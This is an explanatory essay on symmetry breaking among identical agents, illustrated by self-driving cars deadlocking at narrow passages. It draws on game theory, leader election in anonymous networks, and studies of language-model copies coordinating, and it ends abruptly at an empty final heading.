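# How identical agents can take different roles

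## When two identical agents must act differently

Symmetry breaking is the problem of getting identical agents to do different things. It arises when a task has two different parts and nothing about the agents determines who does which. For instance, when a phone call drops, one person has to call back while the other keeps the line free, but each may have as much reason to call as the other. Game theorists study the problem as part of coordination theory, and computer scientists encounter it in networks of identical processors. It also matters in practice because companies now run many copies of the same program side by side.

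*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video that one of its authors, Jakob Foerster, posted in July 2024. Two self-driving Waymo taxis meet at a narrow passage and each tries to let the other through, so neither makes progress. Hayler and colleagues attribute this to caution. Holding back works very well among human drivers, who go when another car leaves the gap open, but it ends in deadlock when the car opposite follows the same rule. Hayler and colleagues also turned the scene into a small test for language models.

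News outlets reported a second stand-off in August 2026. The video in ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026) shows two Waymos in Miami Beach blocking each other from turning. According to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, the cars sit motionless while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right. Neither outlet gives a cause, and Waymo had not answered the newspaper's request for comment, so the video shows only that such stand-offs happen.

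The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars have become much more assertive. In the article, a Waymo representative says that vehicles that are too passive become disruptive. More assertiveness may well help a Waymo among human drivers. But if every car gets the same update, two Waymos that both press forward into a passage one car wide are no better off than two that both hang back. One has to go while the other waits, and changing the same setting in both cars does not make them act differently from each other.

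Cars from different makers can have such a difference from the start, but it does not guarantee that they get past each other. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a Waymo and a Zoox robotaxi meeting head on in a narrow street in Austin, Texas. The Zoox backed up and the Waymo advanced, so they took different roles at once. The street still stayed blocked throughout the video, because the Zoox soon had a parked car behind it and the Waymo kept following closely although it had room to pass.

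### The running example and its mirror image

If we ignore steering and traffic, each of the two agents at the narrow passage has one choice to make, "go" or "yield". They choose at the same moment, without communicating. If their choices differ, both cars get through and both agents score 1. If both choose "go", the cars block each other in the passage, and if both choose "yield", they wait at its two ends. Both agents score 0 in either case. In each cell below, the first number is the score of the agent who chooses the row, and the second is the score of the agent who chooses the column.

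| Running example | Column: go | Column: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: go** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: yield** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is an anti-coordination game, that is, a game in which the players gain by choosing different actions. If the agents score when their choices are the same, the result is a matching game, with the same numbers in other cells:

| Matching game | Column: go | Column: yield |
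|---|---|---|
| **Row: go** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: yield** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents have no conflict of interest in either game, because they always get the same score. In the running example, each would also be content with either role, so selfishness is not what makes that game hard for identical agents.

### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, say 0.7 for "go" and 0.3 for "yield", and picks one at random with those probabilities. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise their expected score (the average over the random draws) by changing only their own strategy.

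In the running example, Row and Column both score 1 when Row goes and Column yields. If either agent alone switches, its score drops to 0, so this profile is an equilibrium. The reverse profile, in which Row yields and Column goes, is also an equilibrium. The other two pure profiles are not, because either agent could raise the score from 0 to 1 by switching alone.

There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose that Column goes with probability *q*. Row then scores with probability 1 − *q* by going and *q* by yielding. If these probabilities differ, Row does best by always choosing the action with the higher one, so Row can mix in equilibrium only if they are equal, which requires *q* = 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Column, so each agent goes with probability 1/2. The four combinations of actions are then equally likely and two of them score, so the expected score is 1/2.

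This equilibrium differs from the two better ones in its symmetry. A two-player game is symmetric if swapping the players leaves it unchanged. Formally, both players have the same actions, and *u*₁(*a*, *b*) = *u*₂(*b*, *a*) for every pair of actions, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are Row's and Column's scores and Row's action is listed first. A player's score therefore depends on the two actions, not on which player it is. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to any number of players. A reshuffling of the players is a symmetry of the game if reshuffling their strategies reshuffles their expected scores in the same way.

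A symmetric profile is one in which every player uses the same strategy, possibly a random one. An asymmetric equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players use different strategies. Both games above are symmetric, but their equilibria fall out differently:

| Game | Equilibrium | Type | Expected score of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | One goes, the other yields (two such equilibria) | Asymmetric | 1 |
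| Running example | Each goes with probability 1/2 | Symmetric | 1/2 |
| Matching game | Both go, or both yield | Symmetric | 1 |
| Matching game | Each goes with probability 1/2 | Symmetric | 1/2 |

Agents that run the same procedure on the same input can play only symmetric profiles. In the matching game, this restriction doesn't lower the best payoff they can reach, because the best equilibria are symmetric. In the running example, it rules out both equilibria worth 1, so the agents reach a good outcome only when their random draws happen to differ.

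Every finite symmetric game has at least one symmetric equilibrium. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) points out that this is a special case of Nash's theorem. The theorem guarantees only that the equilibrium is stable, and in the running example the symmetric equilibrium has half the value of the best outcome.

How much identical agents lose by choosing at random depends on how bad it is for them to make the same choice. Emmons and colleagues imagine two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they drive to the same place. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the team's expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 if they divide the trips. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because every choice has the same expected payoff when the other taxi tosses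 a fair coin.

In another version, both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, which makes it a matching game. The coin toss is again an equilibrium. If both agents raise their probability of choosing one of the actions from 0.5 to 0.6, their chance of matching rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and their chance of differing falls to 0.48. So among the symmetric profiles, the fair coin is the worst when the agents need to match and the best when they need to differ.

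### When each player prefers one of the roles

Drivers usually care who goes first. Game theory has two standard games in which both players want to avoid a clash and each prefers a different way of avoiding it. Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player would rather hold firm, but if both do, the result is the worst of all. With "go" for driving on and "yield" for swerving, the scores might be:

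| Chicken | Column: go | Column: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: go** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row: yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The pure equilibria are again the two in which one player goes and the other yields. If both yield, each gets 2, but this is not stable because either could get 4 by going instead. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 for going and 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4/3 for yielding.

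In battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one (here Row) prefers a concert and the other a football match. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of language models on both games. They describe battle of the sexes as a case where both players want to match but prefer different equilibria.

| Battle of the sexes | Column: concert | Column: football |
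|---|---|---|
| **Row: concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

It looks like a matching game. Yet each player can also describe the choice from their own side, as insisting on their favourite or conceding to the other's, and then the same evening is a game in which the players must differ:

| Battle of the sexes, renamed | Column: insist | Column: concede |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: insist** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
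| **Row: concede** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two tables differ only in the names of the actions, but the second passes the swap test for a symmetric game and the first does not. Emmons and colleagues use a test that swaps only players, and they leave symmetries that also rename actions to future work. The renaming matters for identical agents because a procedure that amounts to "insist on your own favourite" sends one copy to the concert and the other to the football, while "go to the concert" brings them together.

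In the symmetric equilibrium of the renamed game, each player insists with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average. A player who concedes while the other insists gets 1, so both players would prefer even the worse role to randomizing separately. In Chicken, with the numbers above, a player gets only 1 in the worse role and 4/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, so neither has this reason to volunteer for the worse role.

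A fairer plan would give each player an even chance of the better role. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) considers agents who agree that they must act differently but disagree about who should take which role. It proposes as "best for all" that they jointly play one of the two arrangements at random, each with probability 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5 in battle of the sexes and 2.5 in Chicken. But both players must act on the same random draw, and running the same program does not by itself provide one. In an earlier formal model that the paper discusses, versions of the same program cannot synchronise at all and can only test whether their texts are equivalent.

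The running example leaves preferences between the roles out, so that what remains is the difficulty of dividing them.

### What "identical" means

Copies, or identical agents, run the same decision procedure. Given the same input, they take the same action or, if the procedure includes a random draw, have the same probability of taking each action. The definition does not depend on what the agents know, so two cars may be copies even if their software cannot recognise other cars that run it.

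Two agents that share a procedure can still behave differently. Emmons and colleagues note that a strategy can depend on an agent's state, in which case the same strategy leads to different behaviour in different states. Suppose that one program drives every car in a fleet and includes the rule that the car coming uphill goes first. When two of these cars meet on a slope, the one coming uphill will always go first and the other will wait.

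The stand-off therefore needs a second condition: the copies' inputs must not differ in any way that affects the choice. Two cars at opposite ends of a passage never receive exactly the same camera images, since one may face a shop and the other a row of trees. But if the program responds to both images with the same action, or with the same probabilities, this difference doesn't matter and the cars are in the position of the running example. If the program responds to such a detail with different actions, the cars can take different roles even though they are copies. A difference of this kind, perhaps in position or in when a timer ran out, may have released one of the cars in Miami Beach, but we can't tell from the video.

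Software agents can be more nearly identical than vehicles can. Emmons and colleagues observe that two physical agents cannot occupy exactly the same place, whereas customer service chatbots or the nodes of a computing cluster may start from identical conditions. Instances of a language model may or may not start from identical conditions. Sinishaw and colleagues gave separate instances of one model the same kind of game, told them only that their counterparts ran the same model, and describe them as having no player number to break the tie. In one of their experiments, Hayler and colleagues told each model that it was playing with "an identical instance of yourself" but gave the two instances different roles, Alice and Bob. The instances therefore received different inputs, and a procedure that uses the name can have Alice do one thing and Bob another.

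Three things can lead copies that face such a choice with the same relevant input to take different roles: names that tell the agents apart, random draws that each agent makes independently, and differences in the agents' situations.

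## Why identical agents cannot divide roles by reasoning alone

Suppose that two copies meet at the narrow passage and their program responds to no difference between them. The argument that they cannot take different roles has four premises:

1. Both agents run the same decision procedure.
2. Both receive the same input, or inputs that the procedure treats alike.
3. The procedure is deterministic, so a given input always leads to the same action.
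4. The agents act at the same time, so neither sees the other's action before choosing.

If these premises hold, both agents choose the same action. Each applies the same procedure π to the same input *o*, so each agent's action is π(*o*), and a function has only one value for each input. The timing matters because an agent that saw the other move first would have extra input.

In the running example, the copies can therefore only both go or both yield, and the two outcomes worth 1 are out of reach.

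Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) call the same game the "XOR game" in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. They study teams of agents that learn by trial and error and share one policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. More training does not solve the problem for a deterministic team of this kind. Because the agents share a policy, each learning step changes their behaviour in the same way.

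In larger teams, the copies can reach an even smaller share of the outcomes. Three agents who each pick one of three roles have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations of choices, six of which fill all three roles. Copies that meet the four premises can reach only the three combinations in which all three agents pick the same role.

In the matching game, the same premises guarantee success, even if the copies use a procedure as crude as "take the option that comes first in the alphabet". They need no theory about each other and no good reason for their choice. Sinishaw and colleagues describe a similar contrast in language models, where identical reasoning helps in games of common interest but hurts where the roles must differ.

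### Why more thought does not help

The argument makes no assumption about how clever the agents are. Still, one might hope that an agent that thinks about its partner could do better than one that acts on impulse. Suppose that the procedure's first impulse is to go, and that each agent then starts to reason about the other:

| Level of reasoning | What each agent expects of the other | What each agent chooses | Score |
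|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Go | 0 |
| 1 | "The other will go" | Yield | 0 |
| 2 | "The other has thought of that and will yield" | Go | 0 |
| 3 | "The other has thought of that too and will go" | Yield | 0 |

At each level of reasoning, each agent responds sensibly to what the other would have done one level earlier. But the other has also moved up a level, so each further step switches both agents' choices together and leaves them in the same role.

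The two agents would get through the passage if one stopped reasoning a level before the other. But both run the same procedure, which determines when to stop, so they stop at the same level. For one copy to stop at level 1 and the other at level 2, someone would have to decide which copy stops first, and that decision is itself a division of roles.

The agents also never reach a level of reasoning at which they could stop. An agent that predicts its copy correctly expects the action it will take itself, but in the running example a good response to that prediction is the opposite action. No action can therefore match a correct prediction and also be a good response to it. In the matching game, a good response is the same action as the predicted one, so both "go" and "yield" meet the two conditions. Thinking "the other will reason as I do" therefore helps in the matching game but not in the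 running example. A deterministic procedure can't produce the running example's symmetric equilibrium either, since that requires a coin toss.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models that try to anticipate their teammates. They argue that an agent predicting a copy of itself only repeats its own reasoning. In their tests, the predictions were right about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide targets between them, compared with more than 90% when they had to choose the same one.

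Knowing that they are copies does not help the agents divide roles. Each can be sure that the other will do whatever it does, but this gives neither a reason to be the one that goes. Sinishaw and colleagues add that the knowledge can push both agents towards the same rule of thumb. In a game where one player signals to the other with a lamp, language models coordinated worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that they had an identical partner.

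The agents can also act out the levels of reasoning. Two cars enter the passage, see each other and back out. Each now sees a free passage, so both enter again. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this kind of loop. Each agent is a point on a ring and chooses one of two colours, aiming to differ from its neighbours. If all agents start with the same colour and follow the rule "switch when a neighbour has my colour", they all switch at once and their colours match again.

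Some of the models escaped from such loops by recognising from the history that switching had not helped and adopting rules such as waiting a turn before changing colour. Parsaee and colleagues interpret this as the ability to think about one's own strategy. That may well be right, but waiting one turn only postpones the problem if all the agents do it at the same moment. In the escape that Parsaee and colleagues illustrate, three of the five agents held their colour while the other two continued to switch. The agents could act differently because the experiment didn't meet the four premises. Every agent received its own node number, and the model's output was partly random. So the reasoning produced a useful rule, but the agents had to differ in some other way for only some of them to apply it.

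### Why talk does not help

Two copies cannot divide roles by exchanging messages before they choose, although conversation settles many such problems between people. The same procedure produces their messages and their actions, so both copies send the same messages. Suppose that each copy opens with "I'll go first." Each then receives "I'll go first" and replies "All right, then I'll wait," so both have now offered to wait. If they open with "You go first" instead, each has invited the other to go first. More rounds of messages only repeat the pattern in the table above, with the copies telling each other their thoughts.

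Computer scientists proved a general version of this for networks of any size. The standard problem is leader election, in which exactly one processor must become the leader and all the others non-leaders. A leader is enough to divide any set of roles because, as Fokkink points out in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, the other processors can then be given names too, for instance by a tour of the network that starts from the leader.

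The election is easy if each processor has its own number, because the processor with the highest number can win. It is hard in an anonymous network, where all processors run the same program and none has a number or name. Fokkink's real-world examples are the chips in Lego Mindstorms kits, which have no identities, and the FireWire bus, a cable standard for connecting devices, where transmitting identities may take too many resources.

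Angluin showed in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980) that no deterministic program can choose a leader on anonymous rings in general. Itai and Rodeh explain in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* that her result rules out a single program that runs on every processor of a ring of any size and produces exactly one leader in finite time.

The simplest version of the proof uses a ring of three processors that work in step. We label them A, B and C for reference, but the processors do not have these labels. In each round, every processor sends a message to its clockwise neighbour, receives one from its other neighbour, and updates its state, which is everything it has in memory.

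1. At the start, A, B and C are all in the same state, *s*₀.
2. The message that a processor sends depends only on its state. All three states are equal, so all three processors send the same message, *m*₀.
3. Each processor has exactly one neighbour that sends to it, so each receives *m*₀ once.
4. The new state depends only on the old state and the message received. Both are the same for A, B and C, so all three move to the same new state, *s*₁.
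5. The next round begins as the first one did, with *s*₁ in place of *s*₀. The same steps lead all three processors to a common state *s*₂, then to *s*₃, and so on for as long as the program runs.

Being the leader is also part of an agent's state, so if A enters the "leader" state in round 10, B and C do too. In *Leader election*, Aspnes writes that the processors "all put on the crown at the same time." The ring can therefore have no leader or three leaders, but never exactly one.

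For example, three identical processors in a ring might each start with the number 1 and, in every round, send their number to the next processor and add the number they receive. All three hold 2 after the first round, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. If a processor becomes the leader when its number is larger than the one it receives, the ring never has a leader. If a processor instead becomes the leader on reaching 8, the ring has three leaders after the third round.

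The proof holds however much a processor computes between two messages, because Itai and Rodeh's model allows any computation in a single step. The three processors would therefore stay in the same state even if each were excellent at strategic reasoning or had a complete copy of this proof. Telling them that the ring has three members would not help either, because all three would have the same information.

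Itai and Rodeh report that Angluin's own argument used a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state. This covers cases in which the processors do not all act at the same time. Suppose the processors are A, B, C and D in order round the ring, and that A and C act together, followed by B and D. Neighbours may then end up in different states, since B and D already see what A and C have done. But A still matches C, and B still matches D. When one processor becomes the leader, the opposite one does too, so an election is impossible even if each processor matches only one other.

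The shape of the network is essential here. If three processors form a line instead of a ring, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one. A program can make the processor with two neighbours the leader. The two at the ends remain identical to each other, but this doesn't matter when the task is to find one leader.

### What happens when a premise fails

Agents that run different procedures are no longer copies, so the argument does not apply to them, though they may still clash. The other three premises can fail even when the agents are copies.

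Slightly different inputs don't guarantee different roles. Suppose each car measures its own distance to the passage, and the results are 20.0 and 20.3 metres. The rule "go if you are within 25 metres" sends both cars in. A limit of 20.1 metres happens to send one car in and make the other yield, but it will send both in when the next two cars are 18 and 19 metres away.

A rule that compares the cars is better. "The nearer car goes" works for any two unequal distances if both cars agree on which is nearer. If each car estimates both distances and the errors are larger than 30 centimetres, each may conclude that it is nearer, and both will go. If the cars exchange their measurements and compare the same two numbers, they will agree despite the errors, unless the numbers are equal.

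Even a large, obvious difference between agents can also fail to give them different roles. Yuan and colleagues called one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", but with random sampling switched off, the two still went for the same targets. They attribute this to the label, which identifies an agent but does not assign it any targets. The agents also need a rule that assigns roles based on that difference.

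Two identical agents may act differently if each tosses an independent coin. But computer programs often calculate their random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and two copies with the same seed draw the same numbers. Patil and colleagues' definition of homogeneous agents requires them to produce the same output whenever they receive the same random bits. Itai and Rodeh give each processor an independent random number generator, so that their draws can differ. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) extends the analysis of leader election to processors with correlated random sources, which include cases between full independence and a single common draw.

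Even with independent coin tosses, identical processors cannot be guaranteed to elect a leader by a fixed deadline. Aspnes derives this from the deterministic proof. Suppose a program with coin tosses were certain to produce exactly one leader within ten rounds on the ring of three. The three processors could get the same results as each other on every toss in those rounds, though this is perhaps very unlikely. They would then remain in the same state, as processors without coins do, so there would not be exactly one leader. Itai and Rodeh therefore settle for algorithms that could in principle run forever but finish in finite time on average.

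**One agent moves first and the other sees it.** This lets copies succeed every time. Both cars can run the rule "if the other car has entered the passage, yield; otherwise go". The first car sees an empty passage and goes, and the second sees the first car and yields. They follow the same rule, but the second car's input includes the first car's move.

The second car has to notice the first car moving before it sets off itself. If it starts a tenth of a second after the first but takes half a second to notice movement, it will set off before it can react. For the procedure, this is the same as both cars starting at once.

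For the same reason, lacking a common clock is not enough to give copies different roles. Fokkink states that no algorithm is guaranteed to finish with a leader in an anonymous network where messages can take any length of time. Differences in delay may help tell the copies apart, but the delays may also be the same all round the ring, and an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish must handle that case too.

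Blanchard and Guerraoui, in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity?*, worked out how much the timing has to differ. A processor's history is everything that could have influenced it so far, including the messages it received and their order. Two processors whose histories have exactly the same form must be in the same state. Blanchard and Guerraoui prove that anonymous processors can give themselves different numbers only if all their histories become different from one another after a finite time. They also give an algorithm that succeeds whenever this happens, as long as the processors know how many of them there are. Differences in timing can therefore be enough without random numbers or an irregular network, but these differences have to come from the processors' surroundings.

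### Choosing who goes first

Copies succeed when they act in turn, so an apparent solution is to let one of them go first. Patil and colleagues describe systems for teams of learning agents in which the agents choose one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account. A fixed order stops the agents from clashing, but the number of steps grows with the size of the team.

Two copies have difficulty deciding who moves first because "move first" and "move second" are again two roles, and the copies must take different ones. If both try to move first, they act at the same time, and if both wait, neither moves. The table of scores is the same as in the running example, with "go" renamed "move first" and "yield" renamed "move second".

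Patil and colleagues turn this into a theorem for any number of agents. In their general version of the game, *n* agents have *n* actions and score only if all their actions are different. They prove that when identical agents each draw the same number of random bits and share them with the others, they have exactly the same chance of solving this game as of agreeing on an order. This is because agents with an order can let the first one take action 1, the second take action 2, and so on, while agents that have already taken different actions can use the action numbers as their order.

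Adding a timer doesn't help identical agents take different roles. Under the rule "if nobody has moved after five seconds, go", both copies wait five seconds and then go together. Writing "agent 1 goes first" into the program doesn't help either, because both copies would contain this line and each would still need to find out whether it is agent 1. Choosing one copy as a referee requires an election, which Angluin's result rules out for identical processors on a symmetric ring.

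A timer does work if the agents already differ in some other way. Aspnes describes an election in which each processor waits for a time proportional to its identity number before it sends anything. Because the numbers are all different, the processor with the lowest one sends first, and the others drop out when its message reaches them.

The objection is sound when something outside the team already provides an order. For example, a server that starts two copies one after the other can notify the second that the first is already running. The copies then need only a shared rule for using this information, such as "the copy that started first goes first". Patil and colleagues don't claim that their own method, which uses random numbers, coordinates better in such cases.

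## Names for actions and names for players

In the rule "the copy that started first goes first", "goes" names an action and "the copy that started first" names a player. The rule works only if both copies understand both names the same way. A common label is a name that all players share and know they share.

A game can lack common labels for its actions, for its players, or for both. Two strangers who have to meet at either the north or the south entrance of a station have common labels for their actions, but none that tell them apart as players. Now suppose that two agents each sit in front of a panel with two unmarked buttons. Each button has a counterpart on the other panel, but the agents don't know which buttons match. One panel is marked "1" and the other "2", and both agents know this, so they have common labels for the players but not for the actions.

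The table gives the best chance of success in a single round with two actions, if the agents can make independent random draws and nothing else distinguishes them or their actions.

| | Common labels for actions | No common labels for actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Common labels for players** | Matching: 1. Anti-coordination: 1 | Matching: 1/2. Anti-coordination: 1/2 |
| **No common labels for players** | Matching: 1. Anti-coordination: 1/2 | Matching: 1/2. Anti-coordination: 1/2 |

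Copies of one program are normally in the lower left cell. They share names for actions, so they can choose the same action every time, but they have no names for the players. If the players also have names, the program can include the line "agent 1 goes and agent 2 yields".

Player names don't help without action names. Agent 2 may know that agent 1 always presses its upper button, but not which of its own buttons corresponds to that one. It has an even chance of pressing the corresponding button, so taking the same action is as hard as taking different ones.

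### Players without a shared description

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied this difficulty for players who have identical preferences and play the same coordination game repeatedly. Such players can still fail to coordinate because each is uncertain how the other will choose among several equally good equilibria. In Crawford and Haller's theory, this uncertainty limits the statistical relationships the players can create between their choices.

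Crawford and Haller express the limit as a constraint called attainability. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, restate it as two conditions on a pair of strategies:

1. Each player's strategy treats alike all of that player's actions that nothing distinguishes.
2. Players whose positions nothing distinguishes use identical strategies.

In a single round, the first condition requires a player with *k* indistinguishable buttons to press each with probability 1/*k*. Whichever button the first player presses, the second presses its counterpart with probability 1/*k*, so this is their chance of matching. If the game continues, the outcome of one round may distinguish actions that were alike before, and the players can use that outcome as a precedent.

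The chance of success shrinks quickly with more players. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) describes four people round a table with four objects that look the same. Each person gets $12 if all four choose the same object and nothing otherwise. Each of the other three matches the first person's choice with probability 1/4, so they all succeed with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, and each person wins about 19 cents on average.

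An agent could always press its upper button, which attainability rules out, but this wouldn't improve the odds of matching. If every way of pairing the buttons is equally likely, a given button on one panel corresponds to a given button on the other with probability 1/*k*. Two copies that always press the upper button will match every time under some pairings and never under the rest, and they can't know which kind of pairing they have.

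Goyal and Janssen raise a different objection, to Crawford and Haller's assumption that players use an optimal attainable pair of strategies, one that gives both players the highest payoff the constraint allows. In the matching game with common action labels, "both go" and "both yield" are equally good pairs. Even if both players are rational and mean well, one may follow the first pair and go while the other follows the second and yields. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players also need a convention that picks one of the pairs.

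Players can't always coordinate just because they can tell the actions apart. Suppose two strangers must choose the same one of two objects, and the objects carry different symbols that neither has seen before. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics point out that the players can see the difference but have no shared ranking of the symbols. If there are three objects and two have the same symbol, both players can choose the one with the different symbol.

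Goyal and Janssen's objection holds for strangers­, but copies escape it, because their shared program picks the same pair for both of them.

Even copies can lack common action labels if the labels depend on viewpoint. Suppose the four objects on the table form a square, one copy sits at each side, and the program's rule is "take the far object on your left". The copies then take four different objects, so they always fail if they have to match, and would always succeed if each had to take a different one.

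### Symmetry as relabelling

The test for symmetric games that Emmons and colleagues use swaps only the players. A broader definition also allows new names for the actions. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics trace it to John Nash's work of 1951 and to a reformulation by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1988. A symmetry of a game consists of

- a reshuffling σ of the players, and
- for each player *k*, a one-to-one map τₖ from *k*'s actions to the actions of player σ(*k*),

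such that *u*ₖ(*s*) = *u*_σ(*k*)(τ(*s*)) for every player *k* and every combination of actions *s*. Here τ(*s*) is the combination *s* after the relabelling. Whoever takes over *k*'s place, with *k*'s actions under their new names, must also take over *k*'s payoffs.

With two players and two actions each, there are eight possible relabellings, because the players can stay or swap and each player's two action names can stay or swap. In the running example, four of them preserve the scores:

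| Relabelling | Players | "Go" and "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stay | Stay |
| Player swap | Swap | Stay |
| Action swap | Stay | Swap for both players |
| Double swap | Swap | Swap for both players |

The other four swap the action names for only one player. Choices that were different become the same, which turns the running example into the matching game. The matching game has the same four symmetries as the running example. If the players share no names for the actions, the two games are therefore the same game written in two ways.

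A common label excludes every relabelling that would change it, and the relabellings that remain limit what the agents can do. This gives the values in the table of four cells:

- **Action labels only.** The player swap remains, so both agents must go with the same probability *p*. They match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 if *p* is 0 or 1. They differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/2.
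- **Player labels only.** The action swap remains, so each agent must go with probability 1/2. They match half the time and differ half the time.
- **Both kinds.** Only the identity remains, and it excludes nothing.
- **Neither kind.** All four symmetries remain, and each agent again goes with probability 1/2.

These symmetries are properties of the game, not of the program that copies share, so two copies may hold positions that no relabelling can exchange. For instance, one may control a lorry and the other a bicycle. They can then divide roles by a rule about vehicles, provided each can tell which vehicle it controls.

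In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) extend the idea to agents that act over many steps and see only part of their surroundings. Their relabellings also cover the states of the environment and the agents' observations. Two agents have the same type if some relabelling puts one in the other's place and preserves the agents' values for every combination of policies. In a single-step game, this reduces to the payoff condition above. Wang and Lawry show that agents can differ in type even if they all receive the same reward. The training method Other-Play uses symmetries of this kind to make agents less dependent on arbitrary conventions.

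### When payoffs do the work of names

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine that each player asks a different game theorist for advice. An adviser can't rely on names such as "player 1" or "action A", because the other player's adviser may have assigned them differently. The advice must therefore form a Nash equilibrium, give symmetric actions equal probabilities, and treat symmetric players equally. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. In the running example, this equilibrium is the fair coin toss.

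Payoffs can make an action recognisable without a name. Suppose two players choose among four objects. Three of them pay each player $12 if both choose the same one, and the fourth pays each player $5 if both choose it. The three better objects are indistinguishable, so players who pick among them at random match with probability 1/3 and get $4 each on average. They do better by choosing the fourth object, which both can identify by its different payoff.

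Symmetric players can also use payoffs to settle on a fair division. In an example by Thomas Schelling, two people each write down a claim to part of $100 and receive what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100. Most of Schelling's respondents claimed $50. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics observe that the players are symmetric but their possible claims are not, since each claim can bring a different amount. They argue that treating the players equally leaves only one equilibrium, in which both claim $50.

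The game also has other symmetric equilibria. If both players claim $100, neither gets anything, but neither can gain by changing only their own claim. If each player claims $40 with probability 2/3 and $60 with probability 1/3, both claims earn $40 on average and no other claim earns more. But $50 each is the only pair of equal claims that uses up the whole sum. Two cars meeting at a narrow passage have no comparable outcome in which both drivers do the same thing.

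### Why player and action symmetries depend on each other

It would be convenient to find the interchangeable actions first and the interchangeable players afterwards. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show with a game for three players that this can fail. Players 1 and 2 each choose A or B. Player 3 also has two options:

| Player 3's choice | Players 1 and 2 match | Players 1 and 2 differ |
|---|---|---|
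| A | Player 1 gets 2 | Player 2 gets 2 |
| B | Player 2 gets 2 | Player 1 gets 2 |

Player 3 gets 1 whenever players 1 and 2 match, whatever player 3 chose. Player 3's options still differ if players 1 and 2 keep their places, because after a match A favours player 1 and B favours player 2. But swapping A and B preserves all payoffs if players 1 and 2 also swap places. Likewise, players 1 and 2 are interchangeable only if A and B are swapped too, so the two symmetries have to be found together.

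In the same game, players can use a name for an action to name a player. Once everyone has a common label for player 3's option A, "the player who gains from a match under A" describes only player 1.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics also found a problem with comparing actions two at a time, as Crawford and Haller's definition does. In the following game, both players get the score in the cell:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | b6 |
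|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **a3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **a4** | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **a5** | −1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **a6** | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Rows a1 and a2 look interchangeable. Swapping b1 with b2 and b4 with b5 turns the scores in row a1 into those in row a2. Similar swaps work for any two of the first three rows and any two of the last three.

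But a relabelling must fit the whole table. Moving b1 to b2 means that a6, which has its 4 under b1, must become a5, which has its 4 under b2. Moving b4 to b5 means that a4, which has its 2 under b4, must also become a5. Two actions can't take the same new name, so no symmetry turns a1 into a2.

A path through the table reveals the hidden difference. The 4 in row a5 is in column b2, the 1 in that column is in row a2, the 3 in that row is in column b5, and the 2 in that column is in row a5, so the path returns to its start after four steps. The same four steps from row a4 lead to row a6, and another four lead back to a4. Row a5 is therefore recognisable, and so is column b2.

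If the players rely on pairwise comparison, the best equilibrium that treats actions that look alike the same way has Row choose at random among a1, a2 and a3 and Column among b4, b5 and b6. They get 3 one time in three, for an average of 1. If they notice the difference that pairwise comparison misses, they can choose a5 and b2 and get 4 for certain. In pure matching games, the two definitions agree, so Crawford and Haller's results for those games are unaffected.

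### Battle of the sexes under two descriptions

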